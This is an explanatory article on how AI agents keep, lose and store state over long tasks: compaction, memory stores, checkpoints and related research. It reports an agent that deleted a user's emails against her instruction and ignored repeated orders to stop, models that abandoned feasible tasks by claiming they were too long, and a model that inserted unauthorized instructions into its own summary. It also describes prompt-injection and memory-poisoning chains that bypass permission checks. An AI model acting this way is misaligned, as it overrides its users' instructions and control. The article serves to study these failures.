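# Stateful and trustworthy AI agents: keeping reliable context over long tasks

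## What an agent's state is, and how it gets lost

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. Agents write software, sort email and operate websites this way, sometimes for hours or days. The model keeps nothing between calls, so something else has to carry forward the agent's state, which is everything from earlier steps that can affect its next action. This includes the goal, the user's rules, the findings so far and the list of things already done. An agent is stateful if its state lasts beyond a single model call or session.

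An agent can lose state and keep working. This seems to have happened in February 2026 to an agent used by Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her Mac mini and had connected it to her email. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent started deleting anyway. Her screenshots show that she told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

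Yue said the same workflow had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction. Compaction replaces older context with something shorter, usually a summary that a model writes. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. That instruction was a side constraint, meaning a user's instruction that governs how the agent does a task and stays in force throughout the work.

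Accounts differ on the damage. Yue described the agent "speedrun deleting" her inbox. The figure of "hundreds of emails", some trashed and some archived, comes from the agent's apology, which Yue shared and The Daily Star quoted in *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Goldman (2026) wrote in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete.

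The cause is less settled than most retellings suggest. When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, the reply began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence against a lost instruction, because her question restated the rule and the model could simply have agreed with it. Yue had also removed every "be proactive" line she could find from the agent's instruction files beforehand. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she thought she might have missed one, and had not worked that part out. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why new orders to stop had no effect. Her account is best read as a plausible diagnosis by the person who was there. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that her post had close to 10 million views, and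 that the researcher Kate Crawford asked from the main stage of Mobile World Congress how people can "delegate to them in a trusted way".

### One step through the harness

A running agent can lose an instruction because the model doesn't store it between calls. According to Letta, a company that makes software for building agents, a language model has only two sources of information: its weights (the numbers set during training) and the text it is given. An ordinary call doesn't change the weights, so the second call starts from the same state as the first. The conversation appears continuous only because software sends the earlier parts again.

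That software is called the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for all the code that runs between model calls, which builds the prompt, runs the tools, shortens the history, and reads and writes memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt that contains the available tools, standing instructions, a description of what the agent may access, the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. The server converts this text into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of one. From these the model generates new tokens, which form a tool call, a request to run the command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command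 itself, so the harness runs it, appends the tool call and the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. The model can then use the README's contents to request an edit. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the user with no further tool call.

Each prompt therefore contains the previous prompt plus some new text. OpenAI's interface offers a way to refer back to an earlier response, but Codex doesn't use it, mainly to keep every request self-contained and to serve customers who forbid OpenAI to store their data. Because Codex resends everything at each step, the total text sent grows with the square of the number of steps. If every step adds *k* tokens, the prompt at step *n* holds *kn* tokens, and the run has sent a total of *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. At 1,000 tokens a step, a run of 200 steps ends with a prompt of 200,000 tokens and has sent about 20 million.

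Servers avoid most of the repeated computation by keeping a KV cache, which stores the "key" and "value" numbers that the model computes for each token it reads. If a new prompt begins exactly as an old one did, the server reuses the stored numbers and processes only the new ending, so the total computation grows roughly in line with the length of the run. A single change near the beginning prevents most of this reuse, so Codex announces a change of permissions by adding a message at the end instead of editing the original. Even with these savings, Red Hat's *From context to dreams* (2026) describes the cache computation for long histories as "massive". The cache is also a piece of the agent's state that sits on the server, where the user can't see it.

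Caching does not help with the other limit, the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output together. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists several of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models at one million tokens, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds cross-Region OpenAI model access for Canadian organizations* (2026). That is enough for a thousand steps of 1,000 tokens each. But a single long log file or web page can take up the space of many steps, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers a single message. A long-horizon task is one with so many steps that its full record may not fit in the window. When a Codex conversation passes a set threshold, the harness compacts it and continues from the shorter version.

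Long tasks are also hard because errors accumulate. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic" over twenty steps. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance of getting all twenty steps right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. An agent may catch a mistake by looking back at what it did, provided the record still exists and is still accurate.

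### Four places, and the moves between them

Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, list four places where an agent's state is kept. The working context is the current prompt and its KV cache. The session log is the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt. The memory store holds information that the agent can retrieve later, often in other sessions. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, websites or an inbox. In the README example, the user's request is in the working context and the session log, and a note that this user likes simple diagrams might be in the memory store. The README is in the environment, so the agent's changes to it remain whatever happens to the other three.

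*ClawVM* (2026) compares the arrangement to an ordinary computer, where the context window is fast working memory, durable stores are the disk, and the harness controls what to load and what to evict. An operating system writes changed data back to disk before reusing the memory that held it, but in the agent setup that *ClawVM* examines, a reset can erase 40 turns of accumulated decisions that the software never saved anywhere else.

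State constantly moves between these places. Reading a web page brings part of the environment into the working context, compaction shrinks the working context, and saving a note copies information into the memory store. Shah and Kathrotia sort failures in these transfers into three kinds.

An agent can copy unchecked content into its notes and act on it later. Shah and Kathrotia report that researchers demonstrated this with a web agent, which read a manipulated product page, stored the instructions it found there, and later recalled them elsewhere in a way that bypassed permission checks. Outdated information can enter the notes the same way, without an attacker.

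A transfer can also lose information by rewriting content. Yue's inbox is the well-known case, if her diagnosis is right, and later experiments on compaction have found users' constraints disappearing in bulk. Information is also lost in the memory store during consolidation, when software merges or rewrites stored memories into fewer or more general ones. For example, a colleague writes, "I think the launch is on the fourth, but check with Ana," and after consolidation the note reads "Launch: the fourth." The note has lost the date's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it changed on the way, so the agent will now treat a guess as a fact.

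The remaining kind is incomplete restoration. Many harnesses save checkpoints, copies of state from which a run can resume, and offer rollback, a return to an earlier state. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and then crashes, and the harness restores a checkpoint from just before the payment. The payment still stands, but the restored state lists the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, produced such a double payment on an existing agent framework without forging or damaging the checkpoint. Each saved part was restored correctly, but the combination of old internal state and current outside world had never existed before. *Planarian* (2026) argues that state management has to cover local and remote state and keep both consistent with the agent's context.

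Smaller versions of this problem occur in daily use. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of three command-line agents, found that deleting a memory file did not remove the note in it, because the session transcript already contained a copy. It also found that resuming a session restored its content and schedules but not its permissions.

One of these failures can lead to another. Shah and Kathrotia give a constructed example in which an agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction and is long enough to trigger compaction, which drops one of the user's rules. The agent then saves text from the page to memory. A later session retrieves that text and does something the user had forbidden. The harness rolls back the files, but the inference server still holds the KV cache from the bad run. They note that no benchmark yet tests such a chain from end to end, although experiments have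 measured the separate links.

### Remembering, and being right to rely on it

People who ask for "stateful" or "trustworthy" agents often want different things, only some of which involve memory. Letta defines stateful agents as systems that "maintain persistent memory and actually learn during deployment", and says a stored message history falls well short of this. Under its definition, the agent has to turn past interactions into memories that change its later behavior, and keep one identity throughout.

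OpenAI and Amazon use "state" in a more operational sense. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) promises a "working context" that carries forward history, the state of tools and workflows, and the limits of the agent's identity and permissions. Developers who use stateless interfaces have to build all of that themselves. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Amazon that developers "don't want to start from scratch every time". The companies have since released Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* describes as a combination of OpenAI's models, the Codex harness and Amazon's own agent platform. It was in public preview at the start of December 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). Matt Wood, who leads AI at AWS, expects agents to run for "hours,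 days, weeks, years", according to Haranas's *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With 'Elastic Pricing'* (2026).

Anthropic starts from trust. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) lists five principles: human control, transparency, alignment with what people want, privacy and security. Memory comes in mostly as a hazard, for instance when an agent picks up a confidential decision in one department and mentions it while helping another. A follow-up, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, describes an agent as a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and warns that a weak harness can undo a well-trained model. (Anthropic uses "harness" more narrowly than Shah and Kathrotia, for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under.)

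In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that the field handles availability well and is making progress on confidentiality, but has never properly solved integrity, which means that data are accurate and nobody has tampered with them. He wants personal data kept in a store separate from any AI system, where the user can correct it and see who has accessed it. The store should be able to prove that its contents are accurate and should resist attackers who try to read or write to it. Schneier has a stake in this idea because he is developing a similar data-ownership protocol at the company Inrupt.

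An agent can achieve Letta's aim without achieving Schneier's. It may recall a note word for word and still be wrong to act on it, because the note is stale, came from a stranger, or was meant only for another task. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) centre *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, on this distinction. Besides asking whether an agent can retrieve an item, they ask what permits that item to influence an action, whose tasks it applies to, where it came from, whether anyone can revise it or undo its effects, and whether it counts as evidence, a preference or a command. They found that research has concentrated on accumulating and retrieving state, with less on governing it or recovering from errors. In *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain*, the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, gives the example of a note reading "always use the production database",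 which is only text until an agent acts on it.

Even if the summary had preserved Yue's rule perfectly, the model could have failed to follow it, because the rule was still a sentence in a prompt. A harness that required a click before every deletion would have protected the inbox whether or not the rule survived.

### Four views of what should carry the state

One view is that models will manage their own context as they improve, so the software around them can stay simple. Another is that a context window will never be the right place for lasting knowledge, so an agent needs a separate memory store that it can write to and search. A third is that the surrounding software should manage context. *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* argues that stronger models will make fewer bad proposals but will not remove the need for durable state, permission boundaries and audit trails.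 A fourth view is that others should be able to check the records, for example through a hash chain, in which each record holds a fingerprint of the one before it so that later changes can be detected.

Few builders hold only one of these views. OpenAI develops both the models and the Codex harness that manages their context. Anthropic trains its models to pause and ask when a task is ambiguous, and it also offers a hosted service for running agents on AWS (Amazon, *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). The dispute is over whether to rely on the model or the system around it when the two conflict, as when a model's summary has dropped a rule that is still in the session log.

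## First view: better models will manage their own context

Code that makes up for a model's weakness is useful only while the weakness lasts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the harness. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer ended tasks early, and the resets were "dead weight".

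Supporters of this view expect much of today's context-management code to become unnecessary as models improve. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods based on search and learning tend to overtake methods built on human ideas about a problem. One such human idea is the rule "Summarize the history when the window is 95% full", which applies at the same point whether the agent has just finished a subtask or is halfway through a calculation. A model that could tell these situations apart could decide for itself when to summarize, and would not need the rule.

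Some evidence suggests that models stop early out of habit and that training can change this. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with *n* disks. Every puzzle fitted within the models' token limits, but models sometimes gave up and said the task was too long. These refusals accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 11% of Sonnet 4.5's. Models overestimated their token use by about 24% when they complained about length and underestimated it by 19% when they didn't. Fine-tuning a model on correct solutions without these complaints cut the behavior by more than half.

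A later model still does something similar. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, an NVIDIA study by Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), a harness warned four models when their context was nearly full. Three mostly compacted their context and continued, but Claude Opus 5.5 mostly returned an answer. The warning may have prompted it to finish, and some of the answers may have been ready, so this isn't a clean counterexample. Still, an engineer who had deleted the resets after testing Opus 4.5 would have had to test again with Opus 5.5. Anthropic also keeps a full session log rather than leaving all context management to the model, because it is hard to predict which tokens later steps will need.

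### Compaction, step by step

Most harnesses still decide for the model when to shorten its history, by comparing the history's length with a threshold after each step. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold at 90–95% of the context window. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, has a default of 90% (UK AISI, *Compaction*). A version of this procedure that runs on Anthropic's servers has a default of 150,000 tokens (Anthropic, *Compaction*).

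If each step adds 4,000 tokens, an agent that compacts at 95% of a one-million-token window reaches that threshold, 950,000 tokens, in about 237 steps. With a limit of 160,000 tokens, the lowest that Salle and colleagues tested, it reaches the limit in 40 steps. A task of 1,000 steps therefore involves about four compactions with the million-token window and about 25 with the 160,000-token limit, and each compaction can lose information.

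When the history passes the threshold, the harness adds a prompt for a summary, which the same model usually writes. Anthropic's default prompt asked for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It didn't mention rules the user had set, but developers could replace it with their own. The harness then discards the old history and continues from a fresh context that contains the summary.

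Harnesses differ in what else they put into that fresh context. Salle and colleagues' setup included the summary, the system prompt and an instruction to continue, so the user's original request survived only if the summary restated it. The NVIDIA team's standard setup kept the initial instructions and the ten most recent events word for word. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's documentation, which a user posted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, compaction kept every user message verbatim and compressed only the rest. If Yue's agent had worked that way, her rule about waiting for approval would have stayed in the context window even if the summary omitted it.

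Providers have started to make the timing of summaries more flexible. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a newer mode in which the developer's application controls when it requests a summary. The application can keep recent turns word for word and continue working while Claude writes the summary.

### Training a model to write its own summaries

A model that has never had to work from its own summaries has little reason to write good ones. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model to do so through reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training makes the behavior in successful attempts more likely. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe a four-step loop:

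1. Composer works until its context reaches a fixed length.
2. The harness inserts a request to summarize.
3. Composer uses some scratch space to think about what to keep, then writes the summary.
4. Composer continues from the summary and a few facts about the state of the work, such as the plan and the remaining tasks.

A single training attempt can alternate between work and summaries, with one reward at the end. Training applies that reward to every token in the attempt, including those in the summaries. If a summary omits a file path that the model needs for the next stretch of work, the attempt is more likely to fail, and training makes similar summaries less likely. The model can therefore learn what to include without anyone having to define a good summary.

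On hard software tasks, Cassano and Rush compared this with a carefully tuned summary prompt that had nearly a dozen sections and ran to thousands of tokens. Summaries from the tuned prompt averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer needed little more than "Please summarize the conversation" to write summaries of about 1,000 tokens, and these halved the errors that compaction caused. In one test, an early version of Composer took 170 turns to get the video game Doom running on a simulated processor, reducing more than 100,000 tokens of work to about 1,000 along the way.

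However, the reward doesn't measure whether each edit to the context was useful. Shao and colleagues point out that a successful attempt can contain wasteful edits, and a failed one can contain useful edits. The reward can also miss constraints set by the user. If a user says "don't touch the billing code" and the tests pass whether or not the agent obeys, a summary that drops this rule earns the same reward as one that keeps it. This training should make models better at remembering what they need to finish a task, but it is less likely to help them remember side constraints unless developers also score those.

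Salle and colleagues describe another trained design, MemAgent, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to maintain a fixed-length memory while it reads a long input. Once the memory is full, the model has to drop something to add anything new. ReSum instead uses a separate model, fine-tuned to write summaries, and then trains the agent to reason from them.

### Letting the model choose when and what to fold away

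In Cursor's loop, the harness still determines when the model summarizes. In Context-Folding, the model can open a branch for a subtask, work there, and return to the main thread with only a summary of the branch. An agent might make thirty calls to find out why a test fails and keep one sentence about the cause. AgentFold trains a model on examples to condense its latest step or merge several earlier steps into one entry. Some commercial tools use similar ideas. According to *CTXAgent* (2026), the coding agent Amp has its model write a "handoff" in place of compaction, and Cline lets the model propose a new task that starts from a summary.

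The timing of summaries matters a good deal. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a small model work on olympiad-style mathematics questions and summarize its context at fixed intervals. When a summary changed whether the model's current answer was right, the answer went from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times, or about 40% of the changes. A hypothetical system that skipped the summary whenever the current answer was already right would have scored 52.9%, compared with 41.4% for the fixed schedule.

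Their method, SelfCompact, captures part of that gain without any training. At regular intervals, the harness shows the model a short rubric and asks whether to compress or continue. The rubric favors compression after a subtask is finished but not in the middle of a derivation, and the model must quote evidence from its work for each condition. If the model answers "continue", the harness deletes the question and the work goes on unchanged. SelfCompact scored 45.5% on the same mathematics questions. On web-search tasks, it added 5 to 9 points over no compaction, at 30–70% lower cost per question.

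This supports the first view only partly, because the models relied on a rubric, written by people and supplied by the harness, to judge when to compact. Without it, some models compacted at unhelpful moments and others hardly ever did. *AutoCompact* (2026) reports that even written rules rarely got its base model to compact before it had to. It solved this by training the model on corrected examples that showed when to compact, what to keep and how to continue afterwards.

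Shao and colleagues give the model the most freedom. They store its live context as an ordinary file, and the model can edit any part of it with normal commands. Models used this to keep scoreboards of other agents' progress, to delete useless search results in bulk and to write their own compacting functions. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions, Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.4% this way with a 32,000-token window. This was a relative improvement of 11% over Codex-style summaries, and it took about a fifth less computation.

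The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did worse with this freedom than with ordinary summaries, at 28.8% against 34.7%. After reinforcement learning, the two methods scored about the same, at 42.5% and 42.1%, and the self-editing version needed about 40% less computation. Part of the training reward was for using less computation. A successful attempt that used an amount *c* received a bonus of (*c̄* − *c*)/*c̄*, where *c̄* is the average for successful attempts at the same question. Failed attempts received no bonus, so a model couldn't earn it by throwing away information it needed. These results fit the claim that stronger or better-trained models learn to manage context.

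The NVIDIA study is the broadest test on recent models. It gave four models the same tools to replace parts of their history with summaries and retrieve the originals later, and compared this with compaction by the harness. On 90 questions about US federal finances with a 32,000-token budget, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56% with the tools, up from 21% with harness compaction. Kimi K3 scored about the same with the tools (43% against 41%) but processed 41% fewer input tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 edited its context in only 4% of tasks and scored lower than with harness compaction at small budgets.

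The gains shrank as the budget grew, which leaves some doubt about how much they matter for an agent with a million-token window, although Devoto and colleagues used small budgets to imitate much longer tasks. Their models also had help from an instruction to consider compacting only when the context was 85% full. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 first compacted at a median of 29% full with a 128,000-token budget. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored about 8 points below the harness without it at that budget and above. GPT-6.1 Sol went back to the archived originals after 19% of its compactions, which it could do only because the harness had saved them.

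### Recursive Language Models

All of these methods put the material in the context window and then look for something to remove. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) instead keeps a long input outside the window from the start, storing it as a variable in a programming session that keeps its variables between commands. The main model sees only a short description, such as the input's length and first few characters, and writes code to examine the rest. The system runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of the printed output. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) tested a variant that limited this output to 20,000 characters for each block of code.

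The code can also call a language model on any piece of the input and save the result in another variable. Suppose the input is ten million tokens of customer emails, and the question is how many people complained about late deliveries. The main model can write a loop that splits the text into single emails, asks a smaller model to label each one, and counts the complaints. Each call processes only one email, and the main model's context window holds little besides the code and the count. The run ends when the code stores an answer in a variable called "Final". The recursion goes deeper if the smaller models can also write code and call models.

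Zhang and colleagues compared this with other methods on tasks that differ in how much of the input matters. These are some of their results with GPT-5 as the main model:

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 (input too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction agent | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
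| Recursive model, no sub-calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, one level | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The compaction agent scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs because the two benchmarks require it to retain different amounts of the input. In BrowseComp-Plus, a few documents out of 1,000 hold the answer, so an agent can forget most of what it reads and still do well. In OOLONG-Pairs, the agent must produce a list that depends on almost every pair of entries in the input. With *n* entries there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 124,750 for 500 entries. The F1 score is high only if the list is both accurate and complete. OOLONG falls in between, since nearly every entry matters but the model doesn't have to compare them all with one another.

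The low score on OOLONG-Pairs is better evidence that the model can't make so many comparisons just by reading than that compaction erased details the task needs. The inputs are only 32,000 tokens long and GPT-5's window holds 272,000, so GPT-5 alone had the full text in its context, and it also scored 0.1. The 70.5 needs a caveat too, because the compaction agent used the small GPT-5-nano to write its summaries to save money, whereas the recursive system used the larger GPT-5-mini for its sub-calls.

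When OpenCode had the input in a file, it did slightly better on BrowseComp-Plus than any of the recursive versions, so most of the benefit there seems to come from keeping the input outside the context window and searching it. The recursive design has a clearer advantage on OOLONG-Pairs, where OpenCode scored only 4.8.

Recursion can also do harm. With Qwen3-Coder as the main model, the OOLONG score fell from 48.0 with one level of recursion to 32.0 with three, which Zhang and colleagues blame on coding errors that spread through the sub-calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which reproduced some of the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports redundant sub-calls, long delays and sharp increases in token use. On a benchmark of long reasoning problems, the recursive version of GPT-5.2 raised the overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but cut the mathematics score from 26.0% to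 5.6%. Hints on how to split up the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0%. Training also helps. After fine-tuning on 1,000 example runs from unrelated tasks, the small Qwen3-8B improved by a median of 28% across the four main benchmarks.

These tests also provide the whole long input before the run begins, whereas an agent's history grows as it works. Shao and colleagues note that whatever a recursive model retrieves still goes into its live context, which keeps growing. The method is therefore better for reading a huge archive than for tracking the agent's own decisions, unless the harness stores those decisions somewhere the model can search.

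### State that people can't read

A model could also carry its state in forms other than text. Cassano and Rush mention research on compacting context into vectors, lists of numbers that the model reads directly, but describe this as much slower than using text so far. A more radical idea is to store context in the model's weights while it runs. In test-time training, software treats incoming text as training material and adjusts some of the weights, so the model can draw on the text after it has left the context window.

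Storing memory in the model's own weights would be the purest form of the first view, but it would be awkward to operate. A provider normally serves many users from one set of weights, and would need to keep separate changes for each user or task. Nobody could inspect the weights to check for a particular rule, or reliably delete a single fact. The compaction services that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI document in 2026 instead return the compacted state to the developer, whose software includes it in the next request.

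But developers can't always read the compacted state. Anthropic describes its version as a summary that Claude writes, and Cursor published one of Composer's summaries in full. That summary is in plain English and includes the detail that the Doom program had not yet produced an image. OpenAI instead returns an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". xAI's *Context Compaction* likewise tells developers not to parse or modify the encrypted content, which has meaning only to xAI's service.

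OpenAI's encrypted item carries forward some of the model's earlier reasoning as well as the conversation, and the method works for customers who don't want OpenAI to store their data. But a user in Yue's position couldn't check whether her rule was still in the compacted state, and neither could an investigator afterwards. A customer who switched providers couldn't take the state along.

A summary can also contain instructions that nobody gave. Shao and colleagues cite a report from OpenAI about a model that inserted unauthorized instructions into its own summary, and these then affected how it did the task. A person reading the summary might notice such a line. A proposal for Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software, would add an optional field for an unencrypted summary that programs can show to users. Under the proposal, this text should faithfully represent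 what the agent retained, but users can't check it against an encrypted item. A developer can always repeat a known rule after compaction, but removing an unauthorized instruction is much harder if nobody outside the provider can see it.

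## Second view: agents need a memory store outside the context window

A finite context window forces a model to leave something out, however well it manages its context. Supporters of a separate memory store conclude that an agent should keep whatever it may need later outside the window, where it can look it up. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mem0* that longer windows "merely delay rather than solve" the problem. In their example, a user mentions being vegetarian, talks about programming for hours and then asks for dinner ideas. Thousands of tokens of code may separate that question from the mention of the user's diet.

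Another argument for an outside memory store is that agents should keep what they learn after a session ends. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session on its hosted agent service starts with a fresh context by default. Without such a store, an agent that learns how a company formats its reports would have to learn it again in the next session. Letta expects the next major advance in AI to come from agents that learn from experience, not from larger models.

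The Agentic AI Foundation argues in *Agent memory* that agents need different policies for compaction, which selects what goes into the next model call, and durable memory, which determines what stays available after the session. For example, a compaction summary should include "the login test still fails", even though that will be useless next month. "This customer wants invoices in euros" may be irrelevant today but worth keeping for years.

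### One memory, from writing to forgetting

Ding and colleagues describe a life cycle in which an agent writes a memory, validates it, organizes it, retrieves it, acts on it, updates it and forgets it. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* describes a command for giving an agent a lesson to remember. A programmer who wants a coding agent to install packages with pnpm can type "/remember always use pnpm in this repo", and the agent decides where to file the lesson.

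Most useful facts come up without a command to remember them. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in 2024, relied on strong cues such as "remember" and missed much of the rest. A background process now reads past conversations and writes memories from them. Mem0, a company that sells memory software, used to focus on what the user said and often ignored statements by the agent, such as "I've booked your flight for March 3". It now stores both with equal weight. This preserves a record of completed actions, but if the agent was wrong about the booking, the store will keep the error too.

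Ding and colleagues call validation "the missing gate". *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes a system that has such a check. The system attaches evidence to stored facts and gives each fact one of four verification statuses. When memories compete for space in the prompt, better-verified ones score higher. A note about pnpm would rank higher if a tool had found pnpm's files in the project than if it rested on a passing remark. The system's 2,200 software tests confirm that its parts work as designed, but they don't measure whether agents that use it make fewer mistakes.

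Over many sessions, a memory store collects duplicates and contradictions. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a background job that reads a store and up to 100 session transcripts, merges duplicates, replaces stale entries with the latest value and writes the result to a new store. The old store stays unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. This offers some protection against the job recording a guess as a fact, provided somebody does the comparison.

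Once the harness or the agent brings a note back into the context window, the note can influence the agent's actions without any visible sign. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored preference can fill in the default arguments of a tool call, so the agent may run pnpm without saying why. This is convenient, but the preference becomes outdated if the team switches to another tool.

Stored memories sometimes need to be updated. *Uni-Mem* (2026) trains a model to manage memories and gives it a tool that replaces a record's text but keeps its ID. The model should use this tool only to correct or replace the same fact, and create a new record for anything else. Some memories go out of date just because time passes. OpenAI's system can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

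Forgetting often means hiding a memory without deleting it. *Weighted Memory Tree* (Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026) gives each memory a retention score between 0 and 1. Whenever the software considers an ordinary memory for the prompt and leaves it out, it multiplies the score by ρ^*m*, where ρ is a decay rate and *m* is the number of times in a row the memory has been left out, up to a cap. With ρ = 0.9, leaving a memory out three times in a row lowers its score from 1 to 0.9 × 0.81 × 0.729, or about 0.53. Elapsed time alone does not change the score. When the combined score for a branch of the task falls below a threshold, the software stops offering that branch to the model but keeps the record.

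On 127 research questions, this forgetting method raised the accuracy of three small models by an average of 10 percentage points compared with keeping the full history, and used about a third fewer prompt tokens. Each question started with an empty memory, so the experiment tested forgetting within a task, not across sessions. The method could also hide a rule that seldom seems relevant, so a designer would have to exempt the user's side constraints from it.

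### From MemGPT's paging to Letta's files

The best-known early design for such a store is *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), published when the standard GPT-4 could read about 8,000 tokens. It borrows the idea of paging from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk as needed.

MemGPT divided the context window into read-only instructions, a small block of notes that the model could edit, and a queue of recent messages. It also had two databases outside the window. "Recall storage" held every message, and "archival storage" held any other text the model saved. The model moved information in and out of the window by calling functions. It could set a flag to continue immediately after a call, which let it run several searches before answering the user.

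When the prompt reached a warning level, such as 70% of the window, the software inserted a message about "memory pressure" so that the model could save what mattered. When the window was full, the software removed a fixed amount of the queue, such as half a window's worth, and wrote a new summary from the old one and the removed messages. With GPT-4's window of 8,192 tokens, these settings give a warning at about 5,700 tokens and later remove about 4,100. The removed messages stayed in recall storage, so the originals were still available if the summary was poor.

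In an early test, GPT-4 answered 92.5% of questions about past conversations correctly with MemGPT and 32.1% without it. But without MemGPT, it had only a lossy summary of those conversations. Each history consisted of five sessions of about a dozen messages, or about 3,000 tokens at the 50 tokens per message that Packer and colleagues assume elsewhere, so the full text would have fitted in the context window. The result supports keeping the original messages instead of relying on a summary, but it is little evidence on whether paging beats a window that is long enough.

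A model also needs some indication that there is something to look for. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory blindness" for cases where an agent has no indication that a critical fact exists in storage. These mistakes are hard to notice because, unlike a failed tool call, removing the wrong record returns no error and just makes the next answer slightly worse.

Packer and Wooders later founded Letta, which has since moved from special memory functions to ordinary files. Letta's *MemFS* explains that each agent has its own repository in git, the version-control system programmers use for code. Files at the top level go into the system prompt on every turn, and Letta recommends putting important preferences and critical rules there. Other folders stay out of the window until the agent needs them, but an index lists them. This reduces memory blindness because the agent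 can see that a folder exists before opening it.

The memory has no vector index by default, so the agent searches it with the same file tools it uses for code. Every saved edit becomes a version in git. Background agents can work on separate copies of the memory and merge their changes later. One of them backs up a cluttered memory, then reorganizes it into 15 to 25 focused files.

If Summer Yue's rule about waiting for approval had been in a top-level file, compaction of the conversation would not have removed it. The model could still have edited the file or ignored the rule. Letta made the change because agents can now use all their coding skills on their own memory, for example by writing a script that searches every file. The design therefore benefits from stronger models, as supporters of the first view would expect, but it doesn't rely on the models to hold the memory.

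### Files with permissions and a version history

Anthropic's managed memory, which is in public beta, also uses files but gives the developer more control over them. A memory store appears as a folder in the agent's workspace, and the service adds a note about it to the system prompt. A session can have up to eight stores, each either read-only or writable. The file system enforces this, so the agent can't change a read-only store even if its context contains instructions to do so. A company could share one read-only store of standards among all its agents and give each customer a separate writable one. Stores are writable by default, so a developer who wants this protection has to set them to read-only.

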